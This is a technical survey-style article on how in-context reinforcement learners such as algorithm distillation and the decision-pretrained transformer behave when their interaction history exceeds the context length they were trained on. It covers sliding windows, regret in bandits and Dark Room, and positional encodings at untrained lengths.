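# Behaviour of in-context reinforcement learners beyond their training context length

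## How in-context reinforcement learners use their history

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) is the ability of a sequence model, usually a transformer, to improve at a new task by conditioning on its own past interaction with that task, while its weights stay fixed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to increase the total reward. If the policy is a neural network, the algorithm adjusts it by changing the weights. An in-context learner's weights are trained before it meets the task, so only its input changes from one attempt to the next, as the record of observations, actions and rewards grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the rise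 in performance as this information accumulates "in-context improvement".

Developers train these models on histories of limited length, mostly because of cost, and then often run them for far longer. Whether performance then keeps improving, levels off or declines depends on what the model receives as input once its history is longer than those in training.

Some vocabulary first. One step of interaction (observation, action, reward) is a transition. Transitions come in episodes, after each of which the environment resets, and the rewards of one episode sum to its return. The task stays the same across episodes, so a discovery in the first can pay off in the second. The usual measure of how well a learner uses its time is regret. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the regret of a policy as the gap between its expected return and that of an optimal policy.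 Summed over K episodes, with $V$ for expected return, $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy and $\pi_k$ for the learner's policy in episode $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_k)\big].$$

Once a learner acts optimally, its cumulative regret stops growing and the curve goes flat. A learner whose return plateaus below the optimum adds the same amount of regret every episode, so its curve rises in a straight line. The curve gets steeper if return collapses.

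### Attention

A transformer turns its input into a row of tokens, each a vector, and lets every token draw information from the others through attention. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys. In the causal transformers common in ICRL, a token can draw only on itself and on tokens before it. Written out for the token at position $t$, the weight on an earlier token $j$ is

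$$\alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

and the output is the average of the values under those weights. The weights sum to one however many tokens there are. No maximum length appears anywhere in the formula, so nothing in attention itself stops anyone from feeding in a longer history than the model had in training. The formula also contains no trace of where token $j$ stands. Information about position has to come from a separate signal, the positional encoding, which some in-context learners have and others lack.

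### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm as it learns. Their method, algorithm distillation (AD), has four steps.

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the source algorithm, separately on each of many training tasks, and save everything it does from its first clumsy episodes to its last. For their small grid worlds they collected 2,000 such learning histories.
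2. Cut a random subsequence of length $c$ out of a random history. It has to span several episodes, but it is shorter than the full history, because the cost of a transformer grows with the square of its input length.
3. Train the transformer to predict each action in the subsequence from what came before it.
4. Put the model in a new task with an empty context. It samples an action, the transition goes into the context, and so on. The context is a queue that holds the last $c$ transitions.

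The training loss in step 3 is the negative log-likelihood of the source algorithm's actions,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $n$ runs over histories, $o_t$ is the current observation and $h_{t-1}$ is the preceding history, which in practice reaches back no further than the start of the cut.

Imitation produces improvement here because the source algorithm was improving. To predict the algorithm's next action well, the model has to infer how good the policy in the context is and then output something slightly better. Laskin and colleagues checked this with a control they call expert distillation, which uses the same architecture and multi-episode contexts but trains only on expert trajectories. In most of their environments it failed to learn in context, so long contexts alone do not account for the effect, though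 they are necessary. The first signs of in-context learning appeared when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, work out what a perfectly trained AD model would compute. Write $x_t$ for the history up to the current observation, $M$ for the task and $P_\phi$ for the behaviour of the source algorithm $\phi$. Minimising the loss gives

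$$\pi(a_t\mid x_t)=\sum_{M}P_\phi(M\mid x_t)\,P_\phi(a_t\mid x_t,M).$$

The history therefore identifies the task (the first factor) and determines what the source algorithm would do next in that task (the second). The derivation holds only for histories that the source algorithm could have produced and that the model received in full. Training on cuts of length $c$ covers every input length up to $c$, since each action in the cut has a different amount of history before it, but it does not constrain the model's output for an input of length $c+1$.

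### The decision-pretrained transformer

A year later Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the idea of imitating a learner. A training example for their decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) consists of a query state $s_{\text{query}}$, a set $D$ of $n$ transitions from some task, and a label: the optimal action $a^*$ for the query state in that task. The model learns to predict the label from every prefix of the set,

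$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{n}-\log M_\theta\big(a^*\mid s_{\text{query}},D_j\big),$$

where $D_j$ holds the first $j$ transitions. As in AD, this covers every length up to $n$ and none above it.

The transitions need not show any progress. In one of their grid worlds, Lee and colleagues used a random policy to collect 100 steps per set and computed the labels with a simple rule (walk vertically until level with the goal, then horizontally). Because all the competence comes from the labels, the method requires knowing the optimal actions for the training tasks or having a good substitute. Labels from agents trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm worked nearly as well.

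At test time, DPT can run offline, on a fixed set of transitions that someone else collected, or online, which is the mode that matters for long histories. In online mode, the set $D$ starts empty. The model samples actions from its predicted distribution for one episode, and the whole episode is added to $D$ before the next one begins. The context therefore consists of the model's own behaviour, which was never the case in training.

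If the trained model matches its training distribution exactly, a slightly modified DPT is provably equivalent to posterior sampling, which draws a task at random from those still plausible given the data and acts optimally for it. Lee and colleagues use this equivalence to derive a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of episodes $K$. The average regret per episode would then shrink towards zero, which rules out a permanent plateau. But the result assumes training sets of $KH$ transitions, where $H$ is the episode length. The model gathers the same number of transitions in $K$ test episodes, so the guarantee does not extend beyond the training context length.

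Real models fall short of the ideal even within that length. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested DPT on multi-armed bandits, tasks with a single state in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown average payouts. A posterior sampler for these bandits should ignore the order of past pulls. But when they sorted the same pulls by reward, the model's action probabilities shifted systematically at every context length they tried. Their DPT, unlike the original, had a learned positional encoding, but this was not the main cause. A version designed to ignore order still failed to act as a posterior sampler when they replaced each arm's rewards with different ones that had the same average.

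### Dark Room

Most of the experiments on long histories use some version of Dark Room. In Laskin and colleagues' version, the agent starts each 20-step episode at the centre of a 9 by 9 grid, with one square as the goal. It observes only its own coordinates. At each step it can move left, right, up or down, or stay put, and it receives a reward of 1 if it is on the goal and 0 otherwise. The goal stays in the same place for the whole run, so there are 81 possible tasks, and the agent can tell them apart only by finding a reward and using that information later.

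Suppose the goal is three moves from the centre. An agent with the goal's location in its history walks there, arrives on its third step and stays, for a return of 18. An agent that arrives on step 10 and then stays gets 11, a regret of 7 for that episode. An agent that never reaches the goal gets 0. Even a goal in the corner is only eight moves away, so a good policy is simple once the location is in the context, and most possible failures involve finding the location or keeping it in the context.

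Lee and colleagues use a larger 10-by-10 room with 100-step episodes, and the agent starts in the corner at test time. Returns from the two versions are not comparable, and neither are context lengths, because 100 transitions make five episodes in the smaller room and one in the larger.

### Four lengths and two cases

Phrases like "a long context" can refer to at least four different quantities in this literature.

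The training context length is the longest history, in transitions, that the model received as input during training. The test window is the number of most recent transitions in its input at test time. The training-history horizon is the full length of the learning histories from which the training contexts were cut. Total interaction is everything the agent has done in the test task so far, including what is no longer in the input.

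In Ma and colleagues' setup for AD in the 9 by 9 room, the source algorithm takes 100,000 steps per task, spread over 100 parallel streams. The horizon, which is the length of each stream's history, is therefore 1,000 transitions, or 50 episodes. The AD model has a context of 240 tokens. Observation, action and reward each take one token, so the model trains on slices of 80 transitions, or four episodes, from that history.

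Suppose this model runs for 100 episodes on a new goal. Over the first four, its history grows from 0 to 80 transitions, all lengths that occurred in training. On the first step of episode 5, the full history would exceed the training length, which can be handled in two ways.

In the sliding-window case, the test window stays at the training context length. Once the window is full, each new transition replaces the oldest one, so the input never exceeds the training context length even when the total interaction does. In the extrapolation case, the test window is longer than the training context length, so the input grows longer than any used in training. The table shows both cases for the same run, assuming the extrapolation window is large enough to hold the whole history.

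| End of episode | Total interaction (transitions) | The same in tokens | Input, sliding-window case (tokens) | Input, extrapolation case (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 240 | 300 |
| 10 | 200 | 600 | 240 | 600 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 240 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 240 | 6,000 |

A sliding window keeps the input at a length the model saw in training, but it can drop information the model needs. At the end of episode 10, the input covers only episodes 7 to 10, so if the agent last touched the goal in episode 6, the input no longer contains the goal's location. Extrapolation keeps the whole history, but by the end of episode 10 the input is two and a half times as long as any in training. By the end of episode 50 it is twelve and a half times as long and requires about 156 times as many query-key products. A window of intermediate size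 has both problems. For example, a window of 200 transitions would extrapolate from episode 5 and start discarding transitions in episode 11.

Episode 50 is the training-history horizon. From episode 51 on, the agent has been at its task for longer than any source history lasted. With a sliding window, the input may not show this, since 80 transitions from episode 60 can look just like 80 from episode 49. Laskin and colleagues ran their AD agents with a sliding window for 1,000 episodes. For a DPT model trained on separate random sets, the contexts don't come from a longer history, so the horizon equals the training context length.

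Published descriptions do not always make clear which case applies. A model's stated capacity can exceed the length of the histories it trained on. In a bandit experiment, Ma and colleagues gave one AD model a window of 900 tokens, or 300 transitions, but trained it on histories of only 150 transitions. Tests with longer histories were therefore extrapolation, even though the window setting never changed. For DPT, the pseudocode of Lee and colleagues adds every finished episode to $D$ and never removes one. Their model for the larger room has a context length of 100 steps, but the online test runs for 40 episodes, or 4,000 steps, so which case applies depends on how the implementation trims $D$.

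Token counts also cause confusion because models use different numbers of tokens per transition, so context lengths can be compared only when counted in transitions. DPT uses one token per transition, while the AD model of Ma and colleagues uses three. *ReLIC* (2024), which presents another in-context learner, reports a training context length of 512, which it says fits five Dark Room episodes, and evaluates over 40 episodes. At three tokens per transition and 20 steps per episode, 512 tokens would hold about eight and a half episodes.

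*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an experiment that almost perfectly isolates extrapolation. It compares two copies of an agent in SafeDarkRoom, a variant that also tracks a safety cost. One was trained on sequences of 300 steps and the other on sequences of 1,500, and both then ran for 50 episodes with a window of 1,500 steps. The agent trained on shorter sequences was ahead at episode 10, about where its training length ended, but far behind by episode 50. Forgetting cannot explain this reversal, because episodes last at most 30 steps and the window therefore held the entire run.

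## What a sliding window keeps and what it discards

Laskin and colleagues use a queue for AD that holds up to $W$ transitions. Once the queue is full, it contains only steps $t-W+1$ to $t$ after step $t$. In the running example from the 9 by 9 Dark Room, $W$ is 80, or four episodes. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same first-in, first-out rule to a more recent AD-type agent and keeps the queue when the environment resets.

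The queue discards the oldest transitions first, whatever they contain. After step 90, halfway through episode 5, it holds the second half of episode 1, all of episodes 2 to 4 and the first half of episode 5. It keeps the transition in which the agent first touched the goal no longer than one in which the agent stood in a corner. The agent therefore retains information only if its recent behaviour keeps reproducing it.

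Dark Room suits an agent with a sliding window. Once the agent has found the goal, it returns there every episode and collects a reward on most steps, so its latest 80 transitions always contain the goal's location. The window discards the record of squares that turned out to be empty, which matters only while the agent is still searching. During the search, 80 transitions are barely enough. Every episode starts at the centre and allows 20 moves. The 80 squares around the centre divide into four blocks of 4 by 5, so a perfect searcher could sweep one block per episode and finish on exactly the 80th step. Any less efficient search is still going on when its first results leave the window. This probably does an AD agent little harm, because the source algorithm in these experiments (A3C, which adjusts its policy in response to rewards) learns little from a search that finds nothing.

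### Windows that start in the middle of a run

From step 81 on, the agent's input begins at an arbitrary point in its history, often partway through an episode. AD's training data look the same, because most of the random cuts also start partway through a history. In the setup of Ma and colleagues, a cut of 80 transitions can start at 921 points in a 1,000-transition history, and only one of them is the beginning.

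Suppose instead that developers trained a model only on the first 80 transitions of each history. Each transition's position in the input would then always match its step in the source algorithm's run, so the model could learn to judge the stage of learning from position alone. Once its window started to slide, the newest transition would always sit at position 80. The model would keep acting as the source algorithm did at step 80, and its return would level off there. Random cuts prevent this because position in the cut has almost no connection with the stage of learning, so the model has to infer the stage from the behaviour and rewards in its input.

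Laskin and colleagues tested this fairly directly. They filled AD's context in advance with data from a held-out source history in Dark Room, taken from different points between near-random and near-expert behaviour, and then let the model act. AD improved on every starting policy until it was near-optimal, and it got there faster from the better ones, so it evidently didn't need the beginning of the history in its context.

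But the right length and a random starting point are not enough. The expert distillation control had both, and its return in Dark Room still stayed flat or fell. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the expert trajectories in the training data, which never included the exploration that the model needs at the start of a new task.

Random cuts also have a drawback. The first action in a cut has no history before it, and the cut may come from any stage of learning. Given an empty context, the model therefore outputs an average of what the source algorithm did from that observation, across all stages of learning and all goals. At test time, however, an empty context always means a new task. In Dark Room the average is harmless, because a mix of policies for goals in all directions averages out to something like exploration. In other tasks it can be harmful, as a later bandit example shows.

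### Re-indexing the transitions that remain

Each slide of the window changes the position of every transition in it. After step $t$, the transition from step $s$ has index

$$i = s-(t-W),$$

so it enters at index $W$, moves down by one with every new step and leaves after index 1. With three tokens per transition, as in Ma and colleagues' AD model, its tokens move down three places at a time.

Laskin and colleagues used absolute position encodings, which mark each token with its place in the input, so a transition's representation changes as the window slides. The trained model can handle this because random cuts put the same transition at every possible index during training, but the changing representations complicate efficient inference.

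Transformers usually run with a cache of keys and values. In a causal transformer, later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the program can reuse the stored keys and values when it appends a token. Dropping the oldest token shifts the remaining tokens to new indices, but their stored keys and values still reflect the old ones. If the program gives each new transition the last index and leaves the cache alone, then after 80 slides all 80 transitions in the window have the same index, and the indices no longer show their order. If it numbers new transitions upward from 81 instead, it uses positions that never occurred in training.

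The second problem is that a token's stored vectors above the first layer contain information from earlier tokens, including some that have since left the window. With four layers, as in Laskin and colleagues' model, and a window of 80 transitions, information from roughly 320 transitions back can reach the output. The model never learned to use this older information, because in training the first token of each cut had nothing before it. DPT, which has no positional encoding, and models whose encodings depend only on the distance between tokens avoid the stale indices but still have the stale contents.

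The clean solution is to recompute the whole window at every step. With a 240-token window, this means processing 240 tokens per step instead of 3, or 4.8 million instead of 60,000 over 20,000 steps. That is practical for the small models in this literature but would be a burden for large ones. A program could also drop 20 transitions at a time and recompute once per block, but the window would then repeatedly shrink to 60 transitions and grow back to 80. Two agents with the same stated window can therefore behave differently because their programs handle the cache differently.

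### Runs far longer than the window

Laskin and colleagues evaluated AD in Dark Room for 1,000 episodes, about 20,000 steps, and averaged the results over 100 runs (five trained models with 20 test tasks each). If the window held four episodes, the most they found necessary for near-optimal learning, each run was 250 times as long as the window. Return rose and stayed high. It ended slightly below the source algorithm's return and matched that of RL², an agent they trained by ordinary reinforcement learning for a billion steps to do well over several episodes. A sliding window therefore does not by itself make performance collapse, at least in a task where good behaviour keeps putting the information it depends on back into the window.

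Attention maps show how much weight the model puts on each part of its context. The maps come from an environment with 50-step episodes, not from Dark Room, and cover five random seeds. They were plotted at step 200, when the context first filled up, and at step 1,900, when the window's contents had been replaced eight and a half times and it held only episodes 35 to 38. At both steps the model spread its attention over several episodes rather than only the current one, but the maps do not establish what it used the older episodes for.

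An average over 100 runs can hide sharp drops in return within individual runs. On individual Dark Room tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that AD's return sometimes dropped sharply, then stayed low for several more episodes and recovered slowly. They attribute this to noisy feedback, since one unlucky return strongly influences the model's next actions when it has few episodes to go on. The sliding window offers a second explanation, compatible with theirs. In a window of four episodes, one failure replaces a quarter of the evidence. AD also infers from its context how far learning has progressed, so a failed episode resembles an earlier stage and leads the model to predict the actions of a less experienced learner.

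A test outside the AD family comes from operations research. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, trained a transformer to predict optimal actions, much as DPT does, on problems including the newsvendor problem. A seller has to order stock before knowing the demand. Each unsold unit costs $h$ and each unit of unmet demand costs 1. In their version demand is a weighted sum of four observed features plus random noise between 0 and $\bar\epsilon$, and the best order is

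$$a_t^* = w^{\top}X_t+\frac{\bar\epsilon}{1+h},$$

where $X_t$ holds the features and $w$ the weights. The seller has to learn $w$ and $\bar\epsilon$ from experience.

Their training histories lasted 100 steps. For longer tests, they restricted the input to the most recent $\min\{W,t\}$ steps in both training and testing, and ran the model for 200 steps. The model's orders stayed nearly optimal past step 100, and its regret at step 200 was lower than that of the specialised inventory algorithms they compared it with. This also held with censored demand, where the seller sees only sales, not how many more customers would have bought.

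The result is encouraging, but the newsvendor problem is an easy test of forgetting. With uncensored demand, the seller sees the demand at each step whatever the order, so the last 100 steps are as informative as the first 100. Censoring removes only part of this information. The best order covers the whole demand with probability $1/(1+h)$, which is between a third and two thirds because $h$ lies between 0.5 and 2. On those steps, the seller has stock left over and so learns the exact demand. A seller who always orders optimally, without experimenting, would still have 33 to 67 complete observations in an average window of 100. Forgetting should harm performance more in problems where good behaviour yields no information about the alternatives.

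### The price of forgetting in a bandit

In a multi-armed bandit, pulling the best arm reveals nothing about the others. The following calculation is not a published result. Each suboptimal arm $i$ has a gap $\Delta_i$, which is the best arm's average payout minus its own. Assume, in the learner's favour, that a single pull reveals an arm's average exactly. The learner sees only its last $W$ pulls. If an arm is missing from them, the learner pulls that arm. Otherwise, it pulls the arm with the highest average.

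Suppose it pulls arm $i$ at time $t$. The result stays in view for the next $W$ decisions, at times $t+1$ to $t+W$. At time $t+W+1$ it is gone, and the learner tries the arm again. Every suboptimal arm therefore comes round once in $W+1$ pulls, and the regret per pull settles at

$$\frac{\sum_i \Delta_i}{W+1}.$$

In a five-armed bandit whose suboptimal arms have gaps of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a learner with a window of 50 retries each suboptimal arm once every 51 pulls. The gaps sum to 2, so it loses an average of 2/51, or about 0.039, per pull. Its cumulative regret keeps growing linearly and reaches about 39 after 1,000 pulls. (An exact count gives 40, because each suboptimal arm gets 20 pulls in that time.) A learner that kept its whole history would try each arm once and lose 2 in total.

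| Window (pulls) | Regret per pull | Regret over 1,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.182 | 182 |
| 50 | 0.039 | 39 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 20 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 4 |
| Full history | 0 after the first five pulls | 2 |

By comparison, picking arms at random would lose 400. With a window of 50, the model therefore gets most of the available reward, and doubling the window roughly halves the loss. But no finite window eliminates the loss unless the model also keeps a compressed memory of what has left the window.

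Noise raises this floor. If the learner needs $m$ recent pulls of an arm to rule it out, the same argument applies to each of the $m$ pulls, and the floor becomes $m\sum_i\Delta_i/(W+1)$. With $m=3$ and a window of 50, that is a regret of about 118 over 1,000 pulls.

The floor comes from the rule of retrying a missing arm at once, and learners that follow other rules can get below it. A posterior sampler, for instance, retries a missing arm with the probability that the arm is the best, given what is in view. In the bandits of Lee and colleagues, average payouts are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the best arm has an average payout of 0.9, an arm that has dropped out of view has a 10% chance of being better, so the sampler waits ten pulls on average before trying it. It then tries each bad arm about every 60 pulls instead of every 51, for a loss of about 33.

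A learner could also stay with the best arm in its window and never retry the others. It loses nothing if that arm is the best overall, but if it is the second-best, with a gap of 0.2, the learner loses 0.2 on every pull for the rest of the run. In the example with a window of 50, never retrying beats retrying as long as the learner settles on the second-best arm less than about one time in five.

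### Actions that carry forgotten evidence

The calculation assumes that the learner has no evidence about an arm missing from the window, which is doubtful for AD. Suppose the source algorithm is UCB, a standard bandit method that Laskin and colleagues used in their bandit experiment. UCB tries all the arms early and afterwards favours those that have given high rewards or that it has tried too few times to judge. If arm 5 never appears in 50 pulls from late in the run, UCB must have tried it before, and its absence suggests that the results were poor. The window no longer contains those results, but it does contain the choices they influenced. A model trained on such windows can learn this connection, and it should then retry arm 5 about as often as UCB did late in its run, rather than every 51 pulls.

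Bayes' rule shows where this evidence enters. Let $M$ be the task, $\phi$ the source algorithm's action probabilities and $P_M$ the task's probabilities for rewards and next observations. For a complete history $h$,

$$P(M\mid h)\propto P(M)\prod_s P_M(r_s,o_{s+1}\mid o_s,a_s).$$

The action probabilities have disappeared. The source algorithm chose each action from the history alone, so given that history its choice was equally likely in every task, and the factors cancel. Now divide the history into a forgotten part $u$ and a visible part $v$. An observer who has only $v$ must sum over everything that $u$ might have been:

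$$P(v\mid M)=\sum_u P(u\mid M)\prod_{s\in v}\phi(a_s\mid u,v_{<s},o_s)\,P_M(r_s,o_{s+1}\mid o_s,a_s).$$

The action probabilities depend on $u$, and the probability of each $u$ depends on the task. The action probabilities therefore no longer cancel, so the visible actions are now evidence about the task.

DPT's theory excludes this possibility by assumption. Lee and colleagues require the training sets to be "compliant", meaning that the next action depends on the task only through the current state and the transitions so far. Their proof that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling requires this condition. They also prove that two compliant sources that cover the same possibilities, such as Thompson sampling (posterior sampling for bandits) and the policy-learning algorithm PPO, lead to the same ideal model. *OMGPT* (2025), which presents a similar transformer for business decisions, builds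 the same idea into its likelihood, a product over contexts and outcomes with no term for the probability of the actions.

Truncation breaks the condition whenever the data come from an algorithm that learns. A complete Thompson sampling run meets the condition, but its last 50 pulls alone do not, because they depend on earlier results that have been cut. Purely random pulls still meet it after any truncation. A DPT model trained on random pulls would therefore treat a missing arm as untested, even in a window of its own choices, and the forgetting cost derived above should apply almost in full. An ideal AD model would have extra evidence to use. This contrast is also analysis, not a published result, but several experiments show that models can be trained on data that break the condition and can even exploit such data.

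Lee and colleagues trained one DPT model on bandit data in which the optimal arm appeared more often than chance would allow. They say such data violate compliance, because whoever chose the arms already had information about the task. Unlike the standard model, the resulting model resembled a cautious rule that avoids arms with little data, and it did better on new datasets with the same bias. Evidently, a transformer can learn to treat an action's frequency as a sign of its quality. In another variant, they sampled DPT's contexts from the records of PPO agents that had trained for 1,000 episodes per task. A 100-step context omits most of the experience that shaped the policy that chose its actions, so by the argument above it is not compliant either. That model performed about as well as the original DPT.

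AD's training data omit even more. In the Dark environments, Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with 100 parallel actors and saved each actor's history separately. All the actors update one shared policy, so an actor may start walking straight to a goal that only the others had found. In a separate experiment with a single actor, they kept only every tenth episode of each history. AD trained on these thinned histories still learned, and faster than the source algorithm. Models trained on such data routinely see actions whose justification is missing from the context.

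So the agent's own actions could in principle carry evidence from one window to the next. They are less reliable as evidence at test time, because the model generates them. In the training data, a long run of pulls on one arm meant that the source algorithm had compared the arms and preferred that one. At test time, the same run may have started by chance, and a model that treats it as evidence that the arm is better will keep pulling that arm.

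A hypothetical source algorithm plays a two-armed bandit with a gap of 0.4 between the arms. It spends 10 pulls trying both, then commits permanently to the one that looks better, which is the right one 95% of the time. Its histories are 1,000 pulls long, and an AD model trains on random cuts of 50. Only 10 of the 951 possible cuts, about 1%, contain any of the exploration. The rest show one arm pulled 50 times. Given an empty context, the trained model picks its first arm more or less at random. About 99% of the matching training cuts continue with the same arm, so the model does too, and it stays there whatever rewards it receives, because the source algorithm never switched after committing. It ends up with the right arm half the time instead of 95% of the time. Its average loss is 0.2 per pull, the same as choosing at random at every step. Lengthening the window only at test time would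 not help, because the model settles on an arm from the first pull. Training on whole histories would help, because an empty context would then always be followed by exploration, and the model would learn to explore.

In Dark Room, the rewards interrupt this loop. If an AD agent happens to walk up and to the right, its actions resemble those of a trained policy with a goal in that corner. The resemblance ends when the agent arrives and receives no reward, because a trained policy would be collecting rewards by then. The context now looks like an early stage of learning, and the model goes back to exploring. Actions can therefore safely preserve old evidence only where acting on a mistaken inference soon produces rewards that contradict it, and where the source algorithm responded to such rewards.

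This channel may also partly explain the newsvendor result. For the first 50 of their 130 training iterations, Wang and colleagues filled the histories with the optimal order plus occasional noise. The noise became rarer over time, and by step 100, 80% of the orders were exactly optimal. The best order is a weighted sum of four features plus a constant, so five noise-free orders are normally enough to work out the ordering rule without any demand data. Training on such histories therefore favours copying the rule from past orders. In the 200-step test, the past orders were the model's own and were nearly optimal by the time the window began to slide, so copying the rule from them would have kept new orders nearly optimal even if the window had contained too little demand data.

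## Positional encodings at untrained lengths

A test window longer than the training context length contains tokens at positions that never occurred in training, and what the model computes there depends on its positional encoding. Absolute encodings depend on a token's index in the input, and relative encodings depend on its distance from other tokens. A token past the training length can have an unfamiliar index or an unfamiliar distance from another token, so the two kinds of encoding fail in different parts of the history. Below, $n$ is the length in tokens of the longest training input.

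### Learned absolute encodings

A learned absolute encoding is a table with one trainable vector per position. The model adds the vector $p_t$ to the embedding $x_t$ of the token at position $t$. Apart from scaling, the attention score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $t$ is then

$$(x_m+p_m)^{\top}W(x_t+p_t)=x_m^{\top}Wx_t+x_m^{\top}Wp_t+p_m^{\top}Wx_t+p_m^{\top}Wp_t,$$

where $W$ combines the query and key matrices. Only $x_m^{\top}Wx_t$ compares the contents of the two tokens without any help from position.

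If the table has exactly $n$ entries, there is no vector for position $n+1$. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) calls such encodings inherently undefined outside the training range, and in practice the program stops with an error or substitutes some other vector. A table with spare entries is more treacherous, because the program runs without complaint. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, prove what becomes of the spare entries. No training sequence reaches them, so the loss does not depend on them and their gradient is exactly zero at every step. Without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each update, they keep their random initial values. With it, each follows

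$$p_j\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,p_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Lee and colleagues trained DPT with $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.0001$. DPT has no such table, but at those settings an unused entry would still have 99% of its random initial value after 100,000 updates.

Take a table of 900 entries, enough for 300 transitions at three tokens each, and a model trained on sequences of 450 tokens, or 150 transitions. (The long-window AD model in Ma and colleagues' bandit experiment had these sizes, whatever its encoding.) Transition $k$ occupies entries $3k-2$, $3k-1$ and $3k$. Transitions 1 to 150 therefore use the trained entries 1 to 450, and transitions 151 to 300 fall on entries 451 to 900, which are still random. To choose its action at step 151, the model reads 150 complete transitions and the current observation, which is at position 451.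 The token from which it predicts the action is thus among the first to carry an untrained vector. (Strictly, entries 449 and 450 get no training signal either. They hold the last action and reward of a training sequence, after which there is nothing left to predict.)

Sliding the window once the table is full does not help. The newest transitions always occupy the second half of the table, so every later action comes from an untrained position.

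Singh and colleagues measured the harm from untrained positions on a task that depends only on position. A one-layer transformer reads a random sequence and has to output the token a fixed number of places before the end. They trained it on lengths 8 to 16. With a learned table of positional encodings, accuracy was perfect in that range and about 7% at longer lengths, where guessing gives 5%. Attention stayed on a fixed position inside the trained range instead of moving with the end of the sequence. Weight decay shrank the unused entries towards zero but did not change accuracy, so the harm comes from the entries being untrained, not from their size. Neither stretching the trained part of the table over the longer sequence nor reusing its last trained entry helped. A larger model that had to produce a shifted copy of the whole sequence scored 37% at length 48. It still got the early positions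 right, so its score was close to the share of positions it had been trained on, 16 out of 48.

An agent should degrade less than this, at least in Dark Room, because it can match its current coordinates against those in its history through the content term, which needs no position vector. But the untrained vector still goes into the embedding of the current observation, where it acts as noise. The size of the effect depends on how heavily the trained model relies on position, which would have to be measured for each agent.

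### Sinusoidal encodings

The original transformer computed its position vectors from a formula. With embedding dimension $d$ and $i$ running from 0 to $d/2-1$,

$$PE(t,2i)=\sin\!\big(t/10000^{2i/d}\big),\qquad PE(t,2i+1)=\cos\!\big(t/10000^{2i/d}\big).$$

Each sine-cosine pair repeats at a fixed interval, which ranges from about six positions for the fastest pair to tens of thousands for the slowest. The formula gives a vector for every position, however large, and every entry lies between −1 and 1.

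The combinations of values at untrained positions are new, though. With 64 dimensions, the size of AD's embeddings, 15 of the 32 sine-cosine pairs complete at least one full cycle within 450 positions. The other 17 cover only part of a cycle. At position 451, each pair advances by one small step, so the vector is almost the same as at position 450 and the model's output probably is too. By position 900, the slowest pairs have advanced twice as far as they ever did in training. A sinusoidal encoding should therefore fail gradually, rather than at the first untrained position as a learned table does.

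Some evidence fits this. *Context-aware Biases for Length Extrapolation* (2025) tested document retrieval with BERT models, which read text in both directions, after training them on 512 tokens. The sinusoidal version was effective on short documents but failed completely beyond 1,024 tokens, twice its training length. However, models do not always tolerate lengths even somewhat beyond those used in training. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, found that continuing the usual position numbering past the training lengths produced almost no correct answers when models copied, reversed or sorted sequences.

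### Relative biases

Another family of encodings leaves the embeddings alone and adds a number to the attention score. The score between a query at position $i$ and an earlier key at position $j$ becomes $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}+b(i,j)$. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, give four common versions of the bias:

- T5: $b(i,j)=r_{\min\{i-j,\,K\}}$, a learned number for each distance up to $K$, with one shared value for everything farther away.
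- ALiBi: $b(i,j)=-r\,|i-j|$, a penalty that grows in a straight line.
- KerpleLog: $b(i,j)=-r_1\log(1+r_2|i-j|)$, a penalty that grows ever more slowly.
- FIRE: $b(i,j)=f_\theta\!\left(\dfrac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max\{L,i\})}\right)$, where $f_\theta$ is a small neural network, $\psi(x)=\log(cx+1)$, and $c$ and $L$ are learned.

When the input grows to $n+1$ tokens, the only new distance is $n$, between the newest token and the oldest. T5 gives this distance the shared value, which training has already set if $K$ is below $n$. ALiBi and KerpleLog extend their curves to it. FIRE divides the distance term by a function of the query's position, so its network still receives a number between 0 and 1 for long inputs, but the same number stands for a longer distance.

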